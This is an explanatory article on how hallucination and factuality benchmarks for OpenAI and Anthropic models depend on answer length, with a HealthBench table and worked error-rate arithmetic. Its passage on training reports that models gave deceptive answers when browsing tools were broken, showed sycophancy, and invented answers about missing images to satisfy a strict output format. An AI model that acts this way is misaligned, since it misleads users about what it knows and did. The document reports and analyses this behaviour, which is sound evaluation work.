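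A secondary account of GPT-5.5, in the newsletter karozieminski, suggests that OpenAI's models later moved in the opposite direction, towards more detail. According to this account, GPT-5.5's individual claims were right about 23% more often than GPT-5.4's, but the chance of a response containing any mistake fell by only 3%, because the answers contained more facts. The 23% figure is ambiguous. If it means 23% fewer errors per claim, and errors are independent and fairly rare, the answers would have contained about a quarter more claims (0.97 ÷ 0.77 = 1.26).

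For example, an answer with 20 claims and an error rate of 5% has 19 correct claims and one wrong claim. With a quarter more claims and 23% fewer errors per claim, it would have about 24 correct claims and still one wrong. This is an improvement under any fixed penalty for wrong claims, but a response-level error rate would show almost no progress. gpt-5-main's shorter answers would look more successful if judged by that rate alone.

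Relative improvements can also be ambiguous because they may refer to either the number of hallucinated claims or their share of all claims. Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, reports OpenAI's claim of a 52.5% reduction in hallucinated claims on medical, legal and financial prompts, compared with GPT-5.3 Instant. A model could reduce the number by that much by making 52.5% fewer claims of every kind, but shortening its answers wouldn't be enough to reduce the share.

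### GPT-6 and shorter answers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a factuality test based on conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often a new response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. It found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings with very little reasoning. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. The comparison may be unfair to Sol if some flagged errors were its own, because the test would then include questions Sol had already got wrong.

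Both measures favour short answers, since leaving out a claim avoids any error it might have contained. This probably explains little of Astra's improvement, because its answers on the medical test HealthBench were almost exactly as long as Sol's. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also made substantially fewer errors than their GPT-5.6 counterparts, but their HealthBench answers were much shorter.

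If GPT-6 Sol's answers were also 45% shorter in the flagged conversations, brevity could explain much of its improvement. At an error rate of 5% per claim, 64% of answers with 20 independent claims would contain at least one error, compared with 43% of answers with 11. OpenAI doesn't give the length of these answers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The HealthBench results include both length and coverage. OpenAI adjusts the scores because longer answers have more chances to meet a rubric's criteria. An answer of 2,000 characters gets no adjustment. Each further 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points on HealthBench and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians. Answers under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. Each cell below gives the original score, the average length in characters and the adjusted score.

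| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6, 1,764, 57.0 | 64.1, 3,228, 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.1, 977, 53.2 | 59.5, 1,573, 60.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.4, 1,930, 55.8 | 59.8, 3,389, 55.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50.0, 1,255, 54.5 | 61.2, 2,119, 60.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9, 1,760, 58.3 | 68.2, 3,185, 64.7 |

On HealthBench, GPT-6 Sol scored 8.5 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol before the length adjustment, or about 5.4 points for every 500 characters by which its answers were shorter. The loss exceeded the bonus for brevity, so its adjusted score also fell. OpenAI attributes the drop to lower coverage of the details in the rubrics and notes that the answers were shorter than those it had used to set the penalty. On HealthBench Professional, where GPT-5.6 Sol's answers had been twice as long, GPT-6 Sol lost only 1.4 points per 500 characters, and its adjusted score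 rose slightly. Luna's score there improved even before the adjustment, with answers more than a third shorter.

Longer answers have not always scored higher. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the model's HealthBench answers were 24% longer than GPT-5.2's (3,311 characters against 2,676) but scored slightly lower (62.6% against 63.3%). The added text apparently did little to raise the score, although the two models may differ in more than length.

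### What developers say they train on

Developers may not train their models on the measures they publish. OpenAI says that reducing hallucinations was one focus of GPT-5's training, both when the models browse and when they rely on their own knowledge. It doesn't say whether the reward counted correct claims, penalized wrong ones or took length into account. The answers from gpt-5-main contained fewer correct claims, as did those from some research models trained on precision, but a preference for concise writing could have had the same effect.

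The same card is much more specific about other behaviour. To reduce sycophancy (excessive agreement with or flattery of the user), OpenAI scored responses for it and used the score as a reward. It also trained gpt-5-thinking on impossible tasks, such as ones that relied on a broken browsing tool, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. In a test with broken browsing tools, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3. The test closely matches what the training rewarded, so it is more likely that the training caused the improvement.

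*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview card, describes reducing hallucinations as a core training objective. The main measure for factual questions is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, which is equivalent to a one-point penalty for each wrong answer. On a set of difficult questions, the model was right 60.1% of the time, unsure 12.9% and wrong 27%, for a net score of about 33. On questions in 12 languages, it was unsure 55.2% of the time and wrong 12.1%, for a net score of about 21. These figures measure how often the model declines to answer, but not how much it leaves out of a biography. The summary doesn't say whether Anthropic used the net score as a reward.

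Training goals can also conflict. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely than earlier models to invent answers about images that were missing from the prompt. This happened partly because some prompts strictly limited the format, such as "Only output an integer", and the model followed that instruction instead of declining to answer. A single-number answer leaves no room to mention that the image is missing.
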